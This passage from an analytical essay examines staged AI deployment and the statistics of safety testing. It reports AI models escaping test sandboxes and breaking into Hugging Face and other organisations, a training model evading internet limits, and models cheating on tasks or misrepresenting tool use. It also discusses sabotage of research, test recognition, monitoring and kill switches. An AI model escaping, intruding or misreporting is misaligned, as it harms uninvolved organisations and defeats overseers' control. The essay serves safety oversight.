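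OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Even so, by November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). This extends staged access back into the laboratory, since a model needs approval to act even in an experiment.

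Armed forces have used a comparable sequence for decades. Developmental testing checks whether a weapon meets its specifications, usually under controlled conditions. Operational testing then has ordinary soldiers use it under realistic conditions. US law bars major weapons programmes from going beyond low-rate production until the initial operational tests are complete, and it generally keeps the manufacturer's employees out of those tests. By contrast, no law requires OpenAI to wait for its reviews, and the company conducts them itself. An army can also test a missile on an empty range, without exposing the public to it.

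### When the test is itself an exposure

Staged access assumes that little can go wrong in the first stage. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions, and another was a more capable, unreleased model. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, Free Press Journal reported. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) puts the number of affected organizations at three.

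In Transformer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such cases to an aeroplane on a test flight crashing into people on the ground. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread itself might end with the model actually spreading.

A test can be riskier than a public release because testers remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If so, protection was weakest at the stage that was meant to involve the least exposure.

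OpenAI's rules had encouraged this. Its 2025 framework required safeguards against a model's dangerous abilities during development at the Critical level, and for deployment at the High level, where OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and the most advanced training runs, and had not extended it to every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI published its encouraging account of the long-running model on 20 July, but the lessons from that stage had not yet protected people from the Hugging Face break-in, which happened at a different stage and which OpenAI announced the next day.

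OpenAI paused some training and isolated its research systems more strictly. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

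OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from the July attack to test whether its new monitoring would have caught it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The attack was therefore detectable in time, although incidents are easier to detect once they have been studied.

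OpenAI's safeguards did less well on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false. Detection had improved a great deal since July, but the company still couldn't reliably act on the alerts.

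OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It then introduced Control Room, a central system that must authorise a research job each time it asks a model for output. Control Room cuts off the model's output to a job within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction to stop that job. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks every job. This limits the delay in carrying out a shutdown, and a monitor can send the instruction without waiting for a person. Where people make the decision, they could still hesitate for two hours before sending the instruction.

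These incidents don't refute the case for widening access in steps. OpenAI learned from each failure, much as the theory predicts, and the September incident did much less damage than the July one. But a developer has to count exposure from the first time a model uses tools, not from the day of release. It also has to recognise that some of the people exposed, such as those at Hugging Face, never agreed to take part, unlike OpenAI's employees, who chose to use an experimental model.

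### Incidents without a denominator

Once many people are using a model, some will report harm. These reports are hard to interpret because they rarely include the total number of uses. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California is suing OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Eighty incidents in 10,000 runs would be a rate of 0.8%, which would be alarming for agents with internet access, but 80 in 100 million would be less than one in a million.

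A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can count its uses. This is one advantage of staged access over relying on public incident databases, whose operators can't count them. The developer will still undercount harms that happen elsewhere. Reports also increase with use, so if ten times as many people have a model and reports rise tenfold, the model may be as safe as before.

When the total number of uses is unknown, a regulator could judge incidents by phase instead of by rate. The phase would depend on whether a kind of harm has occurred only in simulated tests, in one real case, in several unrelated cases, or across many organisations and countries. The World Health Organization did something similar in 2009, when it based its pandemic phases on where a virus was spreading and not on what share of people had caught it.

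By this standard, break-ins by AI agents went from simulated tests to several real cases involving more than one developer during 2026. This progression is a reason to tighten controls on cyber evaluations, even though nobody has published a reliable rate of break-ins. A regulator could set a response for each phase in advance, such as investigating after the first real case and limiting access once unrelated cases appear.

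Phases can also mislead. The WHO declared its highest phase in June 2009 for a pandemic that turned out to be fairly mild, because the phases measured spread and not severity. Phases also depend on how hard people look for incidents. Anthropic disclosed its breaches after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so part of the apparent progression during the summer may have been old incidents coming to light. A regulator would need to record both when each incident occurred and when it was reported.

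### What a small trial can't catch

Since a developer can't recall a model's weights once they are public, advocates of staged access suggest offering the model on the developer's own servers for some months before publishing them. This helps only if the trial resembles how people will use the published model. People who download a model can train away its refusals and run it without monitoring, so a hosted trial in which the safeguards work well provides little evidence about the downloaded version. To assess that version, the developer would also need to give trusted testers a copy without safeguards and let them train it further.

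Small trials also miss rare failures, since a failure that happens once in a million uses probably won't occur in a few thousand. The usual answer is to keep monitoring as access grows and narrow access again when the failure appears. That works for a fault that loses some customers' files, but not for one whose first occurrence is a catastrophe. Shevlane and colleagues accept that for a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model, even a restricted, scaled-back deployment could pose an extreme risk. Limiting the number of users isn't enough for such a model, because giving even one person access may be too dangerous. The developer has to limit what the model can do for any user, or not deploy it.

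Slow harms are harder to deal with because they may never produce an incident. Transformer describes a model that sabotages its developer's research by altering a few numbers, burying inconvenient results or guiding researchers towards dead ends. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code, so a model would have many opportunities for sabotage. A monitor designed to detect break-ins would miss this, and a wider trial would only spread the harm. Someone has to look for it, preferably someone whose own work doesn't depend on the model.

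### Assessors inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models with the same kind of access as customers, which shows them little about training or internal use. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. They recommend first assessing how a company monitors its own AI agents, how it limits what those agents can do, and whether its models are aligned.

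On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models could work covertly against OpenAI's intentions. The team will assess whether training rewarded this behaviour, whether strong tests provoke it, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

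These assessors will cover the stages in which the 2026 incidents happened, but their access is narrower than the proposal suggests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with doubts about a safety review might well decide to say nothing.

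OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The publication terms are better than those of many earlier audits. According to the terms reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

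GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Apollo's assessment is a four-month pilot that will produce two reports. Four months may be long enough to find out whether a particular training run rewarded deception, but it is probably too short to catch a harm that builds up over a year. OpenAI may also have moved on to another model by the time the second report appears. The assessments would have more influence if OpenAI had to wait for the relevant report before widening access to a model.

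## How much a small number of tests can show

Every staged scheme has to draw conclusions from fewer tests than its designers would like. Advocates of screening trust them more than advocates of provisional classification do, and who is right depends mostly on the rarity of the failure being tested for.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose testers run a model 20 times in a sandbox and it never tries to get out. If it would try in a fraction *p* of such runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. A model that tries in 10% of runs would still pass 12% of the time, so the clean record doesn't rule such a model out. By convention, statisticians rule out only the failure rates that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. For *n* runs, the highest failure rate that remains possible is

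$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero. But a developer with 300 clean runs can't honestly tell a regulator that those runs rule out 10,000 failures in a million uses.

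A few tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it never will. If a model tries to escape once in 20 runs, the testers know for certain that it can make such an attempt, but the rate of attempts could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 22%.

Most capability thresholds concern what a model can do, and a few successful runs can be enough to show this, which favours provisional classification. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on the Zero Energy network, which puts its success rate there at 78% or more and is ample evidence of the ability. Had it failed all 12, a success rate of up to 22% would still have been possible.

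A bound of 14% or 22% is sometimes good enough for a screening test, whose tasks are easier than the real task. But a screen for abilities that an attacker could use repeatedly needs many more runs, because a 14% chance of success per attempt becomes a 78% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

The bound also limits what staged access can guarantee. After *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. If the developer then allows ten times as many uses, it should be prepared for up to 30 failures, whether the trial had a hundred uses or a hundred thousand. Allowing a smaller increase in uses lowers that number.

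### What a prior adds

Testers usually know something before they start, such as how the previous model behaved. Bayesian statistics lets them include it. They describe their initial view of the failure rate with a prior distribution, and the test results turn it into a posterior. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures and *b* clean runs. After *k* failures in *n* new runs, the update is simple addition:

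$$\text{Beta}(a, b) \rightarrow \text{Beta}(a + k,\; b + n - k), \qquad \text{estimated rate} = \frac{a + k}{a + b + n}$$

Here are three evaluators who see the same clean runs:

| Prior | Estimate before testing | After 20 clean runs | After 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| No firm view, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.10% |
| Pessimist, Beta(5, 5) | 50% | 17% | 0.50% |

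After 20 runs, the optimist's estimate has hardly changed and the pessimist's is 20 times higher, so the tests have resolved almost none of their disagreement. After 1,000 runs the gap is about fivefold, and it never gets much smaller, however many runs without a failure follow. Each estimate is by then close to *a*/*n*, so the ratio between the estimates stays close to the ratio between the two values of *a*. This hardly matters for a common failure, because both estimates soon fall below any worrying rate. It matters for a catastrophic failure, because a rate five times higher means five times the risk.

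The last model's record is the obvious source of a prior. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared that record with a new kind of test at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had the unreleased model write a new one. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the researchers checked the forecasts against real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases.

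For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. It gave the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories. Most rates had changed little, so the old rates were already good forecasts. Where the true rate had changed by at least half, the simulation gave the better forecast in 8 of 11 categories, and it was also good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that earlier models handled badly, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%.

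A prior from the last model is good while models change slowly, and fresh tests matter most after a jump. That supports Anthropic's old policy of saving deep testing for large gains, provided that developers can spot a jump without much effort, which they may not be able to do. In the worst forecast, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. In these cases, a model used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a web search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

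To handle categories with no failures, they estimated the rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1) for *K* failures in *N* replies, which is the posterior mean under a Beta(½, ½) prior. With 100,000 clean replies, the estimate is 5 in a million instead of zero. The formula for clean runs gives an upper bound of 30 in a million, and the data give no basis for choosing between the two figures.

### Why testing alone cannot certify very rare failures

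Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. Civil aviation requires that some failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing could not demonstrate such a rate. Three billion hours without a failure would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines 340 years.

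They also doubted the usual workaround, which is to build several independent versions of the software and multiply their failure rates. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in 1,000 will together miss one in a million only if their misses are unrelated, and showing that they are unrelated is about as hard as demonstrating the final rate directly. Developers who combine refusals, classifiers and monitoring have the same problem, because a disguised request that gets past the model may well get past a classifier trained on similar examples.

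Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. For someone who starts with no firm view, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another thousand. An assessor could be confident of a million hours after testing for a thousand only if they were nearly confident of it before the test. That confidence would come from the prior, which someone would have to justify with evidence about how the system works.

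Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. It would take billions of miles to estimate the cars' death rate accurately, rather than just show that it was no higher than the human rate.

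Developers can test AI models more easily in bulk than cars or aircraft because they can run many copies at once. A million tests is practical for short exchanges, and OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations for its simulations. Long tasks are too expensive to test at that scale. At $168 a run, three million runs on Zero Energy would cost about $500 million and would still cover only one small network. Developers can therefore afford the fewest tests for the systems that can do the most damage, which work alone for hours with real tools.

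Testing can't rule out a rare catastrophe, which supporters of provisional classification can cite in its favor. But for the same reason, testing alone could never lower a provisional rating based on such a catastrophe. A developer would need other evidence, for instance that the model lacks an ability the catastrophe requires.

### The cost of looking early and often

Staged evaluation also tempts evaluators to check results as they arrive and act once they seem clear enough, which makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and the developer tests for a difference at the 5% level. One look gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Five evenly spaced looks at the growing data give about a 14% chance of at least one. As Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, a developer that keeps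 looking will eventually find a "significant" difference. A developer can also make the opposite error by retesting a supposedly dangerous model until the result looks reassuring.

One remedy is to plan in advance how many times to check the results and to require stronger evidence at each check. A clinical trial with five planned checks can use a significance level of about 1.6% at each one to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. But AI testers often don't know in advance how many times they will check. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that read financial charts, observes that testers routinely stop early because money runs out, a company withdraws the model, or the interim results look clear.

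The statistician Abraham Wald devised a better method in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. After every run, the tester updates the ratio between how well two hypotheses explain the results so far, and stops when the ratio is large or small enough. Recent work treats this as a bet. A tester starts with £1 and bets against the claim that a model fails in only 10% of runs, with a failure rate of 30% as the alternative. Each failure triples the money (0.3/0.1), and each success multiplies it by 7/9 (0.7/0.9). If the claim is true, the bet is fair:

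$$0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{7}{9} = 1$$

If the claim is true, the bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the tester's initial £1 ever grows to £20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often they look or when they stop. Reaching £20 is therefore evidence against the claim at the 5% level. Three failures in the first four runs would be enough, as would six in the first 20. If the model really fails 30% of the time, the tester needs about 20 runs on average to reach £20.

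Statisticians call methods with this guarantee "anytime-valid". *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that Bayesian tests have the same immunity to early stopping only under certain conditions, though many people believe they always have it.

Zhou and colleagues apply the betting method to audits in which the auditor looks for weak spots and chooses each test based on the result of the last. Many practitioners work this way, with only 10 to 50 cases. The auditor bets that the system scores below an agreed level on some kind of input that is common enough to matter. If the money grows enough, the auditor has shown that the system has such a weak spot, sometimes after as few as 20 cases.

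A second bet opposes the first and is made against the claim that this auditor will eventually find a weak spot. Winning it means the system has passed this particular audit, which shows very little if the auditor is weak. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows the system is robust in general only if the auditor's strategy would find a weak spot whenever one exists, and then only as the testing budget grows without limit.

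These methods suit coarse-then-fine assessment best, because its evaluators expect to revise their verdict as data arrive. They also reduce the number of tests needed for screening. In the example, Wald's original test with a 5% risk of error in each direction would stop in the model's favour after 12 successes in a row. However, stopping early doesn't make rare failures easier to detect. To tell a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million with the same confidence, the tester would need about 330,000 runs without a failure. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) adds that a method can keep its guarantee against false alarms and still have no power to detect anything.

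The tests must also be independent. In *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, multiple pairs of questions come from the same stretch of market history, so the benchmark treats each stretch as one bet. Counting each pair separately would make it seem that there was much more evidence than there was.

### Forecasting beyond the sample

If a model refuses 100 dangerous requests, some of the refusals may have been close calls, but the clean-run formula treats them all as identical. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how close each one was by estimating the request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives the harmful answer if someone sends that request once. A request that the model refuses on almost every attempt might still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

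The most dangerous requests matter most, and a large deployment will contain worse ones than a small test. Jones and colleagues found that the worst requests get worse in a regular way as the number of requests grows. They convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and plot the scores of the ten worst requests against how rare each is in the test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that under fairly general conditions these points will lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger deployment.

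For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. The model might still have refused all 1,000 requests. From 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup>, the exponent shrinks by a third, and on the straight line it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in requests. The worst of 10,000 requests should therefore succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

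To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from samples of up to 90,000. Forecasts of the worst request's elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They report 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

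Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, which is a wide margin. Some missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Many of the experiments tracked the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate, rather than the chance of any harmful answer. Forecasts were closer in a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

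Jones and colleagues tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in requests, but a popular model goes from thousands of test requests to billions of real ones. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of request as the testers, but criminals who learn which requests nearly work will send more of those.

Later work has tried to measure the rare probabilities with less computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how misleading one reply per request can be. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was sent once. When each was sent 10,000 times, it gave a harmful answer at least once to 74% of them. Repeated sampling also changed which of two models looked safer.

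Asking 10,000 times is expensive, so they made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collected its harmful answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version *q* produces answers *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>k</sub>, the estimated risk is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

where *p* is the original model's probability for that answer and *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. With 500 answers, they could estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The technique needs access to the inside of the model, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request can change its risk by several powers of ten, so an accurate figure for one wording says little about the next.

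In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare bad behaviour using only a model's replies. They look for prompts that produce somewhat bad behaviour, search near those for worse, and multiply the proportions that pass each stage. If a tenth pass each of three stages, the final behaviour has a probability of 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they tested only for needlessly long or repetitive replies. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains models so that their worst behaviour is easier to forecast.

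Forecasting helps staged access more than it helps the other approaches. Before each step, the developer could forecast the worst behaviour at the new scale, then check the forecast once access has widened. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a running measure of how close a model is to causing harm. A screening test could also use near misses to flag a model that refused every request but came close to complying with several. Forecasting helps provisional classification less, because a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of 50 won't rule much out.

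### Five long tasks

Tests of the most capable models are often limited by too few suitable tasks rather than too few runs. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take a person 16 hours or more. Even if a model solved all five, the result would show, at the 95% level, only that it succeeds on such tasks more than 55% of the time, barely above the 50% that defines the time horizon.

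METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, or from about one working day to more than a working week. An interval that wide supports no verdict more precise than "longer than a working day", which is a good argument for starting with a coarse scale. If a policy set a threshold at 40 hours, it would fall inside the interval, and provisional classification would treat the model as above it. Running the same five tasks again would hardly help, so evaluators need to build more long tasks and measure how long they take people.

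METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol also depend on how it scores runs in which the model cheated. If a model solves five tasks but cheats on two, its score is either 5 out of 5 or 3 out of 5. Cheating might show that the model can't do the task properly, or that it is resourceful enough to find a shortcut. Evaluators have to decide which of these to measure, however many tests they run.

### Errors that more runs do not cure

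All the bounds above assume that the tests measure the right thing. If they don't, more runs make the wrong answer more precise. Weak elicitation is the clearest case. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an Alignment Forum post, describes a Google DeepMind test of whether a model could do AI research. The company first gave the model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. Running more single attempts would not have revealed the higher score. This problem affects screening most, because quick tests often put less effort into elicitation.

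Contamination can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. If a model has seen the answers to 30% of the questions in training and can answer 40% of the rest, it will score 58%. On a test of dangerous ability, the inflated score exaggerates the danger and leads to some needless safeguards. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, it exaggerates the safety, because the model may recognise the test's wording and still help a criminal who words the request differently.

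Models can also recognise that they are in a test. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled as evaluations 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated conversations that reused real prompts, and almost 100% of traditional tests, which were mostly coding problems written for the purpose. A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but if it does, a lack of failures in testing is much weaker evidence that it will behave well after deployment.

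Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the case for a model's alignment as a prior based on how the developer trained it, followed by an update from tests before release. The update works only if the tests reliably detect misalignment. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is sound, a 15% chance that it misbehaves openly in a tenth of runs, and a 5% chance that it misbehaves in real use but never in tests. Twenty clean runs reduce the chance that it is unsound from 20% to 7.9%. Three hundred reduce it to 5.9%, where it stays, because a model that misbehaves only in real use passes every test. Reducing it further requires a different kind of evidence, such as more realistic tests or an examination of the model's internals.

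OpenAI's simulation is one such test, and it supports the idea behind staged access, that evidence from real use is better than evidence from artificial tasks. But it can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It also gives developers an advantage over their auditors because, as OpenAI's alignment researchers acknowledge, outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations. When the simulation used WildChat, a public collection of chats, instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results were still useful.

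Many tests look nothing like real use. The research organisation Epoch AI examined the biological risk tests in developers' model reports and found that closed questions with automatic marking made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such questions make it easy to compare models, but Anthropic noted in 2023 that multiple-choice tests are much harder to run well than they appear.

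Anthropic returned to the subject on 13 November 2026 with recommendations for building better safety evaluations. Ryan quotes the company in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* as writing, "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it." Its three priorities are to define what a test should measure before running it, to check AI graders against human experts, and to report statistical uncertainty so that readers can tell an improvement from noise. Even the order of the options in a multiple-choice test can change the result.

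Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually. In its own tests, according to Business Standard, one AI model plays the user and adapts to the answers, and the model under test fails if it responds badly at any point. In one example, a user planning a romance scam pretends to be helping a widowed relative find a partner, and each question looks innocent by itself. Anthropic would also count needless refusals, since a model that refuses to discuss suicide at all would score perfectly on a refusal test but wouldn't help someone in a crisis.

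Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns instead of one. This seems to contradict this advice, probably because they were measuring something different. They forecast average behaviour among ordinary users, and their prompts already included the earlier part of each conversation. Anthropic is concerned with people who deliberately work towards a harmful answer, who make up too small a share of ordinary traffic to affect an average. A developer needs both kinds of test, even when the results on one are good.

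AI graders make large tests affordable, but their errors limit what those tests can show. Anthropic warns that they may overlook harmful content, prefer longer answers, or favour models from their own developer. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, then in a million conversations it would flag about 1,000 harmless answers and at most about 10 real failures. People can sort through those flagged answers in a few days. But if the grader doesn't recognise some kind of harm, reviewers never see those answers, and the results look clean however many tests the developer runs. To catch such failures, someone also has to read a sample of the answers that the grader passed.

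## Judging severity before any harm has been observed

With better tests, a developer can estimate more precisely how likely a model is to be dangerous, but choosing safeguards also requires knowing how much damage a dangerous model would do. No test before release measures that damage, so the developer has to estimate it by other means. An error in that estimate can affect the choice of safeguards more than all the testing does.

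### How the size of the loss changes the decision

Suppose, as in the screening example, that safeguards cost 5 if the model turns out to be harmless, and that on a dangerous model they work perfectly and cost nothing. Let *q* be the chance that the model is dangerous and *L* the whole loss from releasing it unprotected. (In the formula *R = npL*, *L* was the damage from one successful attempt.) Safeguards then cost 5(1 − *q*) on average, while going without them costs *qL*, so safeguards are the better choice when

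$$q > \frac{5}{5+L}$$

Suppose also that testers have narrowed *q* to somewhere between 2% and 10%.

| Loss from an unsafe release | Safeguards are worthwhile above | Decision if *q* is between 2% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | No safeguards |
| 100 | 4.8% | Depends on *q* |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | Safeguards |

If the loss is 10 or 1,000, the testers can stop, because no value of *q* in their range would change the decision. Narrowing *q* to between 3% and 4% would settle the decision for the middle row too, but the developer would still need to know which row applies. A test that showed for certain whether the model was dangerous would remove the problem, since the developer could then use safeguards only where they were needed, but few tests of the most capable models come close to that certainty.

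A developer that is unsure of *L* can use its average. If there is a 60% chance that the loss is 10, a 30% chance that it is 100 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000, the average is 136, and safeguards are worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 3.5%. The largest loss accounts for nearly three-quarters of that average, although it is the least likely. If the largest loss had a 20% chance and the smallest a 50% chance, the threshold would fall to 2.1%. The decision therefore depends heavily on the largest losses, about which there is the least evidence.

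### Borrowing from things already tested

Toxicologists have long had a similar problem. People swallow traces of thousands of chemicals, including some from food packaging, that nobody has tested on animals. Toxicologists use an untested chemical's structure and test results for other chemicals to set a threshold of toxicological concern, a daily intake below which the chemical is unlikely to do harm.

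*Correlation of Structural Class with No-Observed-Effect Levels* (Munro et al., 1996) compiled animal studies of 613 chemicals and sorted the chemicals into three structural classes. For each class, Munro and colleagues took the highest dose of each chemical that had no observed effect and found the 5th percentile of those doses. They divided this figure by 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and among people, and converted it to a limit for a 60 kg person. Toxicologists later added stricter limits for two more groups of chemicals.

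| Type of chemical | Limit, in micrograms per day |
|---|---|
| Class I: simple structure that the body breaks down easily | 1,800 |
| Class II: intermediate | 540 |
| Class III: structure that suggests toxicity, or gives no reason to presume safety | 90 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates, which include many insecticides | 18 |
| Chemicals that may damage DNA | 0.15 |

For a new chemical, the method finds an exposure so low that nearly every chemical of the same type would be harmless at that level, without estimating how toxic the new one is. The equivalent for AI would limit an untested model's first users and permissions strictly enough to keep the damage small even if the model were among the worst of its kind.

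Before an AI system has caused any harm, assessors can estimate severity from similar past events, but it can be hard to say which events are similar. For hacking, past break-ins are an obvious reference class. There are many of them, although their costs vary enormously, and the White House put the damage from one attack, NotPetya in 2017, at about $10 billion. For biological weapons, the choice is much harder. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, while natural pandemics have killed millions. An assessor will expect either a handful of deaths or a catastrophe, depending on whether they use deliberate attacks or pandemics as the reference class. More data on either class wouldn't show which one is right.

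The number of cases also matters. Munro and colleagues had 448 chemicals in Class III but only 28 in Class II, so the Class II limit of 540 micrograms depends on the one or two most toxic chemicals in that class. Ten past incidents would be too few to identify the worst 5%. A new chemical is also usually no more unusual than those already tested, whereas a leading AI model is often more capable than every model before it. Toxicologists don't apply the thresholds to some substances, such as metals and the most potent carcinogens, because the reference class is a poor guide to them. Loss of control, which has no past cases, would be an obvious candidate for exclusion too.

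### Tracing the route from ability to harm

Nuclear and aerospace engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by tracing how each one could come about, a method known as probabilistic risk assessment. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply it to AI. An assessor begins with something a model can do, knows or has access to, and follows the steps by which it might cause damage. The assessor can also begin with a disaster and work back to what a model would need to cause it. In the simplest version, the likelihood of the harm is a product:

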